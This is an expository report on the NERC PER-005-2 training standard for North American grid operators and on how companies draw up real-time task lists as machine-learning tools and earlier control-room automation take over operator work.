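# Reliability-related task lists for grid operators when machine-learning tools take over operator tasks

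## Grid operators, their training rule and the tools entering control rooms

In North America, the operators who run the high-voltage grid from minute to minute are trained under PER-005-2, a mandatory reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Each company with a grid control room must list the real-time tasks that keep the grid reliable, train its operators from that list, and verify that each operator can perform the listed tasks assigned to them. Companies are now bringing machine-learning tools (software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) into these control rooms, but the standard has no provisions about them.

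Relieving an overloaded transmission line is difficult because power spreads over every available path, so the operator cannot simply turn the line down. Operators usually change where power enters the grid instead. Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts carries 1,050 because a neighbouring line has just failed. If each megawatt from generator A adds 0.4 megawatts to the line's flow, and each megawatt from generator B takes 0.2 off it, then shifting 100 megawatts of output from A to B lowers the flow by 100 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 60 megawatts, to 990. The operator has to know which generators have that effect, whether B can raise its output quickly enough, and whether the shift will overload another line. Sometimes switching equipment in or out works better, and operators cut off customers only as a last resort.

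If a tool does the search and recommends the shift from A to B for the operator to accept, must the company still train its operators to work out the answer themselves?

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, the text of PER-005-2 with its guidance, includes a sample task for responding to a violation of a system operating limit (a limit on flow, voltage or another quantity within which operators must run the grid). The operator is to implement the correct procedure and bring the loading back within normal limits. The task specifies the result but not how the operator identifies the procedure. A company could therefore argue that an operator who accepts a sound recommendation from a machine-learning tool has performed the task. Its own trainers might answer that an operator who cannot find the remedy unaided will not recognise a bad recommendation either, and will be unable to correct the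 violation when the tool fails.

### Three kinds of control room

The main duties under PER-005-2 fall on three kinds of company. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area, usually spanning many companies' grids, and can direct the others to act when trouble in one place threatens neighbouring areas. A balancing authority matches generation to demand within its area, which keeps the grid's frequency near 60 hertz. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations. Its staff watch flows and voltages and order the switching of equipment.

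All three may help relieve the overloaded line. The transmission operator's staff will probably see the alarm first. Moving output from A to B affects the balancing authority's job, and the reliability coordinator has to make sure that the remedy does not move the problem into another grid. One organisation often holds more than one of these roles. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for instance, is both reliability coordinator and balancing authority for its region.

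NERC defines a system operator as a person in one of these control rooms who operates the bulk electric system, or directs its operation, in real time. (The bulk electric system is, broadly, the network at 100 kilovolts and above and the larger power plants on it.) In PER-005-2 the term always means an individual, although ERCOT and similar organisations call themselves independent system operators. Plant operators at generating stations and field crews who switch equipment do not count. A separate standard requires system operators to hold a NERC certificate, which does not replace the company's own training.

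### How the standard became binding

NERC is a private corporation, and its standards bind American companies only because a federal statute provides for it. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), Section 215 of the Federal Power Act allows FERC to certify one organisation to develop mandatory reliability standards, which FERC reviews and approves. FERC certified NERC. NERC can enforce approved standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them on its own.

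PER-005-2 took the ordinary route. According to NERC's *Project 2010-01 Training*, the NERC board adopted it on 6 February 2014 and NERC filed it with FERC on 7 March. Approval came on 19 June 2014 in FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), together with the retirement of version 1, and the standard took effect in the United States on 1 July 2016. Canadian provinces set their own dates. In British Columbia most of the standard took effect in October 2016, and the provincial utilities commission enforces it. Alberta has written its own version, AESO's *Operations Personnel Training*, with an effective date of 1 July 2029. (AESO is the Alberta Electric System Operator.)

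Version 2 remains the rule in late 2026, and no revision is under way. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft dated 5 August, lists PER-005-2 among seven standards due for a ten-year review. NERC has deferred all seven reviews until it finishes rebuilding its process for writing standards, which it expects to do in the second half of 2027. It gives two main reasons: most reviews begun under the old process would probably stall until the new one is ready, and high-priority projects with near deadlines need the people now. It adds that nobody has raised problems with the seven standards and that none is in an active project, although the same plan names a project to modify one of them, PRC-005-6. No project in the plan concerns PER-005-2. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), from Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance in ERCOT's territory, lists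 standards with enforcement dates as far ahead as October 2029. The list, dated 27 August, includes no personnel-training standard.

In the draft plan, NERC expects most of its standards work over the next three years to concern computational loads (chiefly data centres), cloud technologies, AI tools and the new process itself. But of the 22 unfinished projects the plan names, one is about computational loads, one is about cloud services, and none is about AI tools. For at least the next year, companies will have to fit new tools into a standard whose drafters did not provide for them.

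### PER-005-2 in outline

The standard requires each reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator to create a list of its company-specific real-time reliability-related tasks and to review the list every calendar year. The company may choose how it creates the list, but it must define and document its method. It must build its training materials from the list, deliver the training to its system operators, and evaluate the programme once a year, making any changes the evaluation calls for. NERC calls this cycle a systematic approach to training.

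The company must then verify, at least once, that each operator can perform each assigned task on the list, and keep a record. When it adds or modifies a task, it has six months to verify every affected operator again. NERC assigns this requirement a "high" risk factor and all the others a "medium" one.

Some companies must also give their operators emergency training on a simulator or on other technology that replicates how the grid behaves. This requirement applies to companies that control facilities with an interconnection reliability operating limit, or that have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with violations of one. Such a limit is a system operating limit whose violation could set off instability or cascading outages over a wide area.

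The standard also requires training for operations support personnel, the staff who coordinate or assess outages for the current or next day, or who set operating limits, in direct support of real-time operations. They must learn how their work affects the tasks on the list, but the standard does not require a check that they can perform those tasks. Transmission owners whose local control-room staff can act independently must keep their own task list and verify that those staff can perform the tasks on it. Generator operators must train certain central dispatchers on how their job affects the grid, but do not need a task list.

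Version 1 also required at least 32 hours of emergency operations training. NERC removed this minimum, reasoning that a company's own analysis should determine how many hours its operators need. This makes the task list more important, because without a fixed minimum, a skill that is dropped from the list may also be dropped from the training programme, unless the simulator requirement covers it or the company keeps it as a precaution.

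### Tools that advise and tools that act

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time system operations that distinguishes three modes for AI tools. In decision support, the software supplies information or suggestions and the operator decides what to do. In co-pilot mode, the software works alongside the operator and prepares actions with them. In active control, the software itself acts on the grid.

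For training, it is most useful to distinguish tools by whether a person has to approve each action. An advisory tool, such as decision-support software, recommends actions that a person must approve or carry out. An automated tool, such as one used for active control, carries out actions without needing a person's approval each time.

A co-pilot can be an advisory tool or an automated one, depending on how it is used. If it drafts the instruction to move 100 megawatts from A to B and then waits for the operator, it is advisory. If it sends routine instructions by itself and consults the operator only about unusual ones, it is an automated tool for the routine cases, whatever the vendor calls it. NERC's PER-005-2 has no categories for tools, but a company writing a task list will need some such distinction because the operator judges an advisory tool's proposal before anything happens, but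 has to notice an automated tool's mistake after it has acted.

Much of the machine learning in the power industry meets neither definition. A demand forecast, for example, changes what the operator expects and may change what the operator does an hour later, but it doesn't recommend an action, and the operator still chooses what to do. Automated tools also long predate machine learning. Automatic generation control has been adjusting the output of power plants every few seconds for decades.

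### What grid operators have in use

Forecasting is a natural place for a grid operator to start using machine learning because a poor forecast shows up within hours and costs money or uses up reserve capacity. A mistake in a switching order, the written sequence staff follow to open and close equipment, can black out customers or kill a lineworker.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reviews the tools that the grid operator, which manages about 90 percent of Texas's electric load, already ran and those it was considering. Two forecasting tools were in use. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid hold, individually and in total, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with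 an update every hour. The forecast is an average over seven machine-learning models of different types, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions.

A third tool was still in development in August 2025. ERCOT's dispatch software sets generator output and prices every few minutes, and faulty input data sometimes produces strange prices. Staff were looking for these prices with a rule-based model that was slow and could miss some errors for more than six months. The new tool examines the inputs and prices together to try to find the cause. It supports the market validation team, not the staff who relieve overloaded lines.

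Two items on ERCOT's list of possible future uses are much closer to the opening case. One is to speed up a calculation called security-constrained optimal power flow, which looks for generator outputs that keep every line within its limits even if a piece of equipment fails. The calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to restrict the scope of its real-time studies. The other is to have a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) read measurements from across the grid and suggest adjustments to operators, including when to cut off load in an emergency. ERCOT described its assessments of possible uses as preliminary. None of the tools it listed as already in use recommends actions to operators or takes actions itself.

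Other grid operators have announced plans more often than they have described working tools. MISO, the regional operator for much of the central United States, has said it will use Microsoft's AI technologies to run its markets and plan its system, according to RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is working with Google to move to AI-driven forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, held its first summit on AI on 15 October 2026. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), PJM's own account, presents the day as an exchange of ideas, and a board member urged "responsible optimism" in a keynote.

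*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026), from the software vendor OATI, reports on a panel in Montreal where OATI, the California grid operator and two research organisations discussed field experience. It describes three deployments moving from pilot to production. OATI sells such systems, so its account of their progress calls for some caution.

The report on eGridGPT by NREL, a US national laboratory, describes itself as the first research effort to apply language models to decision making in the control room. The laboratory has since been renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), and its *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) proposes a model that runs on a company's own premises, even on a laptop. This is partly because, according to the laboratory, NERC's cyber-security standards currently prevent control rooms from using any cloud service. ERCOT described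 a limited ability to use the cloud, which may require new definitions in the standards. NERC's project on third-party cloud services could ease the restriction, and its drafters aim to finish by the end of 2026. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is also funding AI to support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reported in July in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

Lack of trust may delay the tools longer than the cloud rules do. ERCOT attributed its slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that in October 2026 utilities were using AI for maintenance priorities and demand forecasts, but were avoiding wider use because outputs were uneven or impossible to audit. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had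 read and done, or why. An operator deciding whether to accept the shift from A to B needs at least part of that explanation within minutes, while the line is still overloaded.

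## How a company draws up its task list

How a company makes its task list determines much of what its operators learn. Under Requirement R1.1 of PER-005-2, the company must create the list "based on a defined and documented methodology", and NERC expects it to have both the method and the list ready for inspection, with the date of the last review. NERC leaves the choice of method to the company. In its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014), which sought FERC's approval of version 2 of the standard, NERC explained that any effective systematic approach will establish what skills and knowledge the job needs, what training would supply them, whether the trainee can do the job, and whether the training works.

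Neither the standard nor its guidance defines "reliability-related". According to NERC, the list must cover all the company-specific real-time reliability-related tasks that system operators perform, including emergency tasks. This requirement rules out a deliberately partial list, but it doesn't help a company decide whether a disputed task is reliability-related.

NERC grades violations by severity. Having no list is severe and skipping the yearly review is moderate, but there is no grade for a list that leaves out a task. An auditor who found a serious omission would probably have to argue that the company had not really used a systematic approach.

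### The generic list that NERC dropped

NERC once planned to give companies a generic task list as a common starting point. NERC's *System-Personnel-Training*, the project page for version 1, shows that the list was posted with the first draft in September 2006. Under the second draft, NERC's *System Personnel Training* (2007), each company would have had to select every task on the list that its system operators performed, then add any other reliability-related tasks they performed. The list had 69 general control-room tasks, 87 transmission tasks and 97 generation tasks, plus sets for emergencies and for interchange, the scheduled transfer of power between areas.

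Companies had 45 days to comment on the draft, and many objected. NERC's *Consideration of Comments on 2nd Draft of System Personnel Training Standard* (2008) prints their objections beside the drafting team's replies. CenterPoint, Entergy and Madison Gas and Electric all said that one listed task, monitoring real-time market prices for accuracy, had nothing to do with reliability. Ohio Valley Electric said the same of preparing daily reports.

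Other companies complained that the list included work their operators didn't do. San Diego Gas & Electric pointed out that engineers may do the next-day reliability analysis, and asked whether NERC now considered those engineers system operators. The Lower Colorado River Authority (LCRA), a Texas utility, listed about a dozen entries that did not fit its transmission operators, mostly because ERCOT, support staff or other market participants did the work.

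NYISO, the New York grid operator, objected to the wording. Six of the emergency entries began "Prepare for a capacity emergency by" and then named an action, such as postponing maintenance or reducing voltage. (In a capacity emergency, there is too little generation to meet demand.) NYISO argued that the action is the same whatever the cause, so the task should not include the cause. It also asked how anyone could measure competence at a task that amounts to "respond to".

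The team removed the list. It told one objector after another that it had done so and that each company is responsible for developing its own, but it did not explain which objection had persuaded it. The stronger reason for the removal is probably that companies divide the work differently, since better editing could have fixed only the wording. Ohio Valley Electric had argued directly that operational differences between companies were so extreme that a common starting point was unnecessary.

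Removing the generic list left auditors with less to compare a company's own list against. Manitoba Hydro had warned that most utilities would keep their lists to a minimum and that no audit team would be able to tell whether a task belonged on one. NERC answered that it could impose larger fines on companies that were untruthful when certifying their own compliance. Larger fines deter lying, but they don't help when a company honestly believes that its short list is complete.

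### The Department of Energy's method

ERCOT asked for a guiding document like the US Department of Energy's because it thought the draft left too much to auditors' interpretation. The team responded with a list of references. The first reference in PER-005-2's guidance is now the Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook*, a manual the department wrote for its nuclear facilities in 1994 and reaffirmed in 2014. It divides the work into five phases: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The analysis phase produces the task list. The handbook contains no requirements, even for the facilities it was written for.

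When FERC approved version 1, it considered whether to make this method compulsory. Utilities disagreed, according to its Order No. 742 (Federal Register, 2010). Baltimore Gas and Electric wanted the handbook to become mandatory across the industry, calling it the most stringent set of standards available and the one with the longest record of success. Wisconsin Electric feared that FERC was about to make the method mandatory by accident, because the commission had relied on the department's method to explain what it expected of a training programme.

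In paragraphs 44 and 45, FERC refused to mandate the method but called it "a particularly good and relevant model to use". It reasoned that the department had designed the handbook for nuclear facilities, which belong to the same general industry as electric power facilities, and had written it for readers who were not already using the method, as most companies under the new standard probably were not. FERC also noted that the department had acknowledged that the full classical method can take a great deal of time and labour, and that mixing it with quicker methods often gives the best result. Facilities with a working programme should check and supplement it rather than discard it.

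The best known of the quicker methods is the table-top session, in which a small group of people who know the job analyse it in one room. The Department of Energy's *Table-Top Job Analysis* (1994) explains how to produce a task list this way, and the department still lists it as current. NERC's guidance for PER-005-2 omits that manual and instead lists the department's *Table-Top Needs Analysis* (1997), which helps a team decide whether a performance problem calls for training. The department cancelled the 1997 manual in February 2016, five months before PER-005-2 took effect in the United States, after a survey found that its sites rarely used the handbooks and had their own processes. A company that copied NERC's reference into its documented method would therefore be citing a withdrawn manual on a different subject.

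### Collecting the candidate tasks

In a table-top job analysis, a facilitator takes experienced workers and their supervisors through the job over two or three days. The method assumes that expert workers can describe their job better than anyone else, and that the tasks successful workers perform adequately describe it. The needs-analysis version uses two to five people who do the job, one or two of their supervisors, one or two other experts if useful, and one to three training specialists. A control room could sensibly use the same mix for its task list.

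A group of operators will readily recall routine tasks, such as taking a line out of service for maintenance, but they may forget the steps for a rare one, such as rebuilding the grid after a blackout, which most of them have done only in a simulator. So the company also needs written sources. Its operating procedures and emergency plans contain tasks that nobody has performed for years, and NERC's other standards impose control-room duties that the procedures may omit. Watching operators at work reveals tasks that the written sources leave out. When a line overloads, the procedure may list only shifting output from generator A to generator B, while an observer also sees the operator call the neighbouring control room to find out whether the failed line will soon be back.

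The old generic list can still help a company draw up its own, though no company has to use it. Quality Training Systems, a training firm with its own generic list, sharply criticised NERC's version but accepted that it would help companies starting out. The entries on automatic generation control, an older automated tool, are especially useful for a company bringing in new ones because they cover supervisory and fallback tasks. In the NERC draft, operators were to select the right mode for the software, watch how generating units responded to its signals, suspend it when necessary, and control generation by hand after a component failed.

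The department recognised a weakness in the table-top method that matters for new tools. In the section of its handbook titled *Purpose Of Table Top Job Analysis* (1994), it stressed that some jobs, especially newly created ones, may not have any experts, and that analysts may then need another method. When a company installs software that recommends how to relieve overloads, even operators who have relieved them for twenty years are not yet experts in judging its recommendations. The company would have to learn what that work involves from simulator trials, other users of the tool and the people who built it.

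### Deciding which tasks belong

Each candidate must then be a task that operators perform in real time, a requirement NERC made explicit by adding "real-time" to version 2. This excludes next-day analysis, even if a system operator sometimes does it. The task must also be reliability-related. NERC does not define that term, so the company needs to include a definition in its method.

A narrow definition of a reliability-related task might include a task only if doing it badly or late could push the grid outside its limits, leave generation and demand out of balance, or delay recovery from an outage. A broader definition would add tasks that supply information for those decisions, such as checking that substation measurements are accurate. The broader definition seems safer because an operator who trusts a wrong measurement may miss a real overload or try to relieve one that doesn't exist.

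Two companies can have different task lists that are both correct, because their operators do different jobs. Suppose one is a utility that runs its own power plants and lines. Its operators choose the generators and order the shift of 100 megawatts from A to B, so that task goes on the list. The other is a transmission company in a regional market, where a separate operator dispatches the generators. LCRA described this arrangement in its NERC comments, saying that its transmission operators did not redispatch generation, except perhaps when restarting a dead grid. The second company's list would include reporting the overload, switching equipment and cutting off customers on instruction, but not choosing between A and B.

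Companies whose operators do the same job can also have different lists if they define "reliability-related" differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a task involving market prices belongs on the list. Madison Gas and Electric said that "reliability is not based on economics". Entergy was less sure what the entry was for, and asked whether NERC wanted operators to watch how pricing affected reliability. That reading has some merit, because the faulty data behind ERCOT's strange prices could also send generators the wrong instructions. A company could reasonably list the task if it expects its operators to notice such prices and question the dispatch, or omit it if it leaves prices to its market staff. An auditor can check whether each company followed its own written definition, but has little basis for preferring one definition to the other.

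### How finely to divide the work

Companies also have to decide how much work counts as one task. Quality Training Systems found that entries in NERC's generic list varied widely in scope. The firm thought "Direct and/or regulate the operation of the transmission system," which covers most of a transmission operator's job, was too general to train operators on. It thought "Manually calculate net interchange when needed," a single calculation, might be just a step in a larger task.

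The amount of work covered by one task can vary widely, as the handling of an overloaded line shows. The generic list in the NERC draft spread this work over at least ten entries, including responding to a violation of an equipment rating, redispatching generators, starting the procedures for relieving a loaded line and telling the affected areas. It had two almost identical entries for asking the reliability coordinator to deal with an overload. PER-005-2's guidance covers the central part of the work in one sample statement about returning the loading to within normal limits. Judging by its comments on the emergency section, NYISO would have merged tasks wherever operators take the same action for different reasons.

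| | Generic list (2007) | NYISO's comments (2007) | Guidance in PER-005-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates one task from another | Often the event that prompts it | The action itself | The condition, action and result together |
| Example | Six separate ways to prepare for a capacity emergency | One task for reducing voltage, whatever the cause | One task for correcting a limit violation |
| Likely size of list | Several hundred tasks | Much shorter | Depends on the company |

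Dividing the work into more tasks increases the number of checks needed for verification. Verifying 20 operators on 250 assigned tasks each takes 5,000 checks, compared with 1,200 if each has 60 tasks. But when a small task changes, the company has to verify only that task again. If the company has put all overload work into one entry, a change to any part of it may count as a modification of the whole.

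Large entries can also hide changes in the operator's job when a tool starts doing part of a task. An entry for relieving overloads may stay the same after a tool takes over the search for a remedy. Separate entries for finding the remedy, checking it and carrying it out would show the change. This is a reason to divide tasks at the points where a tool might take over, even if the rest of the list stays fairly coarse.

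### Writing the statement and its standard

A task statement gives the condition, the action and the standard that the result must meet. NYISO wanted to remove the conditions, and it was right for some of the generic entries, because an operator restoring customers' supply does much the same thing whatever caused the outage. But the condition can change how hard a task is. Bringing on extra generation is harder in the emergency ten minutes after a large plant has failed than with six hours' warning, when operators have time to plan. A company that drops the condition may test its operators only on the easier version of the task.

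NERC's guidance keeps the condition. Its *PER-005-1 Reference Document* (2007), which accompanied the draft with the generic list, already contained the two sample statements that now appear in PER-005-2. These statements are much better than many entries in the list, such as "Respond to light load conditions", which has no standard.

To set the standard for a task, the NERC guidance suggests asking how quickly or accurately the operator must perform it, with what quality, or what response the customer must give. Some answers are numbers, such as the limit on a line's loading, which anyone can check against the figure on a screen. Other tasks have a result that an assessor can observe but not measure. In the second sample statement, for example, the operator is given a tag (the electronic record of a planned transfer of energy between areas) submitted for scheduling, and must ensure that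 all the transmission rights (permissions to use the lines along the route) are assigned to it. The assignment must follow the company's tariff (its published terms of service) and the standards of NERC and the North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB).

To check this task, an assessor would open the finished tag, compare the rights on it with the route, and look up the rules. The tag is either correct or incorrect, so no score is needed, but the check depends on how well the assessor knows the rules. The statement has no deadline, so any time limit has to come from the documents it cites. For a task that operators must finish within minutes, the company would do better to put the time in the statement, where the trainer, the operator and the assessor will all see it.

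### Rating the tasks

Once a company has listed its tasks, it has to decide how much training each one needs, from half an hour with a colleague to a week in the simulator. In the Department of Energy's method, people who know the job rate each task in a survey for difficulty, importance and frequency. The company averages the ratings and, based on the effect on its operations, sets the cut-offs between categories such as very difficult, moderately difficult and not difficult. It then runs each task through a decision tree. Difficulty and importance normally carry more weight than frequency.

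Trees of this kind usually lead to no formal training, initial training, or initial training with regular refreshers. A company that reduced the ratings to yes or no might set its outcomes like this:

| Difficult? | Important? | Frequent? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Initial training |
| Yes | Yes | No | Initial training and regular refreshers |
| Yes | No | Yes | Initial training |
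| Yes | No | No | No formal training |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Initial training |
| No | No | Yes or no | No formal training |

Frequency matters most in the second row. Operators who relieve serious overloads every week stay in practice by doing their job, but those who see one a year will forget and need refreshers. Kansas City Power & Light similarly argued in its comments to FERC that continuing training was necessary only for non-routine tasks. FERC answered in the Federal Register that any systematic approach includes continual training to refresh operators' knowledge, but it did not require separate refreshers for each task.

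The department's method uses this tree to select tasks for training, but PER-005-2 also requires a check on every assigned task on the list. If a task is rated "no formal training", the company must still verify that its operators can do it. The rating doesn't justify taking the task off the list either. To remove it, the company would have to show that the task is not performed in real time or is not reliability-related.

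Averages can also mislead. If half the operators rate a task 5 for difficulty and the other half rate it 1, the average of 3 suggests a moderately difficult task, even though half the operators find it very hard. The trainer may learn more from the spread of the ratings than from their average.

When a machine-learning tool helps with a task, the company must decide whether to rate the task as done with the tool or without it. Once a tool recommends remedies for overloads every day, for example, operators seldom work one out unaided. If the company rates the unaided task, its difficulty and importance stay high while its frequency falls, and the decision tree calls for more training than before. If it rates the task as done with the tool, the difficulty falls and the refreshers may disappear. The method works as designed either way, so the company should choose before it sends out the survey.

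### Approving the list

PER-005-2 doesn't specify who must approve the list. The manager responsible for the control room is the natural choice, since that person usually decides which operators perform which tasks. The verification requirement covers only the tasks assigned to each operator, so the approver should look for tasks assigned to nobody as well as tasks missing from the list. The company then dates the list and keeps it with the method used to produce it. NERC expects companies to keep their evidence for three years or back to their last audit, whichever is longer.

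The company should also keep a record of the candidate tasks it rejected, with a reason for each, although no rule requires it. Manitoba Hydro complained that an auditor could not tell whether a task belonged on the list. From this record, the auditor can at least see whether the company considered the task and why it was left out.

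## What earlier control-room automation left for operators to do

Long before machine learning, computers took over four jobs that grid operators had done by hand: adjusting generators from second to second, working out the state of the grid and what a failure would do to it, dividing demand among power plants at the lowest cost, and forecasting demand. In most large control rooms, this software is part of, or linked to, the energy management system (EMS), the main software for measuring, analysing and controlling the grid.

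NERC drafted a generic task list in 2007, when all four functions were in wide use, so the list is a useful record of the work that remained for operators. NERC dropped it after companies objected, so it is evidence of how one team described the job rather than of what companies later adopted.

### Automatic generation control

Automatic generation control keeps a balancing authority's generation in step with its demand and its agreed trades with neighbours. Every few seconds the software calculates the area control error (ACE), which in simplified form is:

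ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's frequency bias, a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 hertz. It determines how much the area must help when frequency drifts across the interconnected grid. Suppose an area with a bias of −50 should be exporting 200 megawatts but is exporting 180, while frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. The first term is −20. The second term subtracts another 10, so ACE is −30. The area is generating 30 megawatts too little, so the software signals some of its generators to raise output.

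Before this software existed, dispatchers watched the frequency and the meters on the lines to neighbouring areas, then telephoned power plants to ask for more or less. About a dozen of the 97 generation tasks in NERC's draft concern the work the software left to operators. They were to choose its mode, suspend it and take over by hand. They were also to use its performance to diagnose faulty measurements, compare hourly meter totals, agree with neighbours on adjustments for known metering errors, and make sure the software still worked on backup power.

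In one entry, operators monitor area control error (ACE) "to determine if the calculation is correct", and in another they calculate it manually as necessary. An operator can't tell whether an ACE value of −30 is right just by looking at it, so operators need to know how to do the calculation to check the software as well as to work without it.

### State estimation and contingency analysis

A control room receives thousands of readings of flows, voltages and switch positions, and some are wrong or missing. The state estimator looks for the set of voltages across the network that best fits the readings. It does this by minimising the sum, over all readings, of

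(reading − value implied by the model)² ÷ (expected error of the meter)²

so that accurate meters count for more. As a much simplified example, suppose three equally good meters put the flow on one line at 1,050, 1,046 and 960 megawatts. The best fit is their average, about 1,019. The third reading is 59 megawatts from that figure, roughly twice as far as either of the others. The estimator marks it as suspect, drops it and arrives at 1,048. A wrong switch position causes more trouble, because the model then describes a different network and may find no voltages that fit the readings.

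Contingency analysis starts from the estimate and simulates the loss of each piece of equipment in turn. In the opening case, the line that overloaded might have been carrying 800 megawatts just before its neighbour failed, and the neighbour 500. If half of the neighbour's flow would move to the remaining line, the program would predict a load of 800 + 0.5 × 500 = 1,050 megawatts, above that line's limit of 1,000. With that prediction, the operator could have shifted generation before the neighbour failed.

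Operators once relied on individual meters, a wall diagram and studies that engineers had done days or months earlier. They now have to judge whether the program's results are believable, track down missing readings, and decide what to do about the overloads it predicts. Support engineers often repair the model.

The draft list does not mention the state estimator. One task is to perform "reliability analysis (actual and contingency)", regardless of the tool used. Another is to evaluate, test or confirm the accuracy of "reliability assessment tools", and a third covers the accuracy of incoming measurements. No entry describes assessing the grid after the estimator has failed. The drafters included real-time contingency analysis and offline analysis tools in their topics for emergency training, so they may have expected trainers to cover that situation.

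### Economic dispatch

Economic dispatch decides how much each generator should produce. If losses and line limits are ignored, total cost is lowest when all generators that aren't at their output limits have the same marginal cost, which is the cost of one more megawatt-hour. Suppose the marginal cost is 20 + 0.05P dollars for generator A and 30 + 0.05P for generator B, where P is the generator's output in megawatts. If demand is 1,000 megawatts, A should produce 600 and B 400, since both then have a marginal cost of $50.

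Moving 100 megawatts from A to B to relieve the overloaded line then adds $500 an hour, because the extra output from B costs an average of $52.50 per megawatt-hour and the reduction at A saves an average of $47.50. A dispatch program that includes line limits makes this trade-off automatically. Software in regional markets such as ERCOT's has therefore been solving much of the opening case every few minutes for years. Operators there still decide which limits the program must enforce, and they step in when it finds no solution or its instructions look wrong.

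Dispatchers used to calculate economic dispatch with cost tables and special slide rules. The entries for this task in NERC's draft would apply equally to them and to their successors: "Dispatch generation resources economically while maintaining system reliability", and "Apply the principles of economic dispatch to generating units". Neither entry mentions the program that now does the calculation. The closest entry to a check on the program's output is the disputed one on monitoring market prices.

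### Load forecasting

A forecasting program relates past demand to temperature, time of day, day of the week and holidays, then applies that relationship to the weather forecast. Forecasters once did something similar by finding a past day with similar weather and adjusting its demand curve from experience. Operators still correct forecasts much as they did before these programs. If demand at 2 p.m. is 3 percent above the forecast and the cause looks likely to last, an operator might raise the 5 p.m. forecast from 10,000 megawatts to 10,300.

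The draft list had almost identical entries for developing and adjusting forecasts, both "using actual load data and correction factors". Other entries covered compiling forecasts from the companies that supply customers, and monitoring how estimated demand compared with actual demand. Operators would do this monitoring the same way whether the estimate came from a person, a formula or ERCOT's seven machine-learning models.

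### Which kinds of work the list named

The entries differ sharply in how much they reveal about the software:

| Function | Checking the tool | Switching it off | Working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic generation control | Several entries | One entry | Two or more entries |
| State estimation and contingency analysis | One general entry on assessment tools | None | None |
| Economic dispatch | None, unless the entry on prices counts | None | Entries suit work with or without a program |
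| Load forecasting | Comparing estimated with actual demand | None | Developing the forecast |

Automatic generation control probably got the fullest treatment because it acts on the grid without an operator's approval. An operator who distrusts a forecast can ignore it, but has to suspend generation control to stop it from changing power plants' output. The pattern is a reasonable guide for machine-learning tools, although it comes from a single abandoned draft. It suggests that companies will readily write supervisory tasks for tools that act automatically and may overlook them for tools that only give advice.

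Some analysts describe operators' tasks without mentioning the tools. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US Department of Energy, summarises the work of the three kinds of control room in nine reliability-related tasks and lists the software in a separate table. One of the nine is maintaining the balance between demand and resources, which was also part of the job when dispatchers telephoned power plants.

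The same report nevertheless assumes that operators can do without the software. Cassiadoro and colleagues write that control-room staff will accept a new tool only if, among other conditions, they can take manual control when it malfunctions. That ability is of little use unless somebody in the room still knows how to do the work.

### The half-hourly assessment

For one of the four functions, NERC's standards specify what must happen when the software stops. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment is performed at least every 30 minutes. If the assessment or routine monitoring shows that the grid has exceeded a system operating limit, the company must start its plan for correcting it. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Operational Analyses and Real-time Assessments* (2020), a draft of version 3 of IRO-008, keeps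 the same half-hourly duty that version 2 gave reliability coordinators. Balancing authorities must monitor their areas but don't have this duty.

NERC defines the assessment as an evaluation, using real-time data, of existing conditions and of the conditions that would follow a failure. It must account for factors including demand, generation, outages, equipment ratings and the condition of protective equipment. State estimation and contingency analysis usually supply most of this. The definition doesn't specify whether a person must do the evaluation, and it allows a company to obtain the assessment from its own systems or a third party.

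Ross and Hunter (2020), in *Get Control of Yourself*, a column in the newsletter of ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance, took a firm position. They described the assessment as a human one, based on what the two programs and other sources show. It follows, in their view, that if either program goes down, "an RTA must still occur". (RTA is short for real-time assessment.)

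A newsletter column can't add to a standard, and a company could cite the words about internal systems in reply. But no matter who does the evaluating, the requirement has no exception for software failures, so a company whose programs have stopped must still find some way to assess the grid within the half hour.

The evidence that companies keep doesn't always show that an operator was involved. TOP-001-6 accepts dated computer logs, which may show only that a program ran at 14:05 and 14:35. Ross and Hunter acknowledged that companies used to concentrate on producing such logs, and wrote that "Simply running the studies isn't enough". They advised companies to define what operators should review in the results. A task statement for the assessment could do this by requiring the operator to identify the most serious predicted overloads and act on them.

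### Assessing the grid without the software

NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) sets out what operators can do as more of the system fails. Companies may use other methods, but NERC's compliance staff will give deference to the ones in this document.

When measurements still arrive but the assessment programs are not solving, a transmission operator can rely on its reliability coordinator's programs if they represent its grid accurately and the two have agreed on a process beforehand. The transmission operator's own staff keep watching actual flows and alarms. They can also run studies offline from current data, or compare current conditions with a study done in advance. A company with a simple network may need only distribution factors, like the 0.5 in the earlier example, to estimate how much flow would move after a failure.

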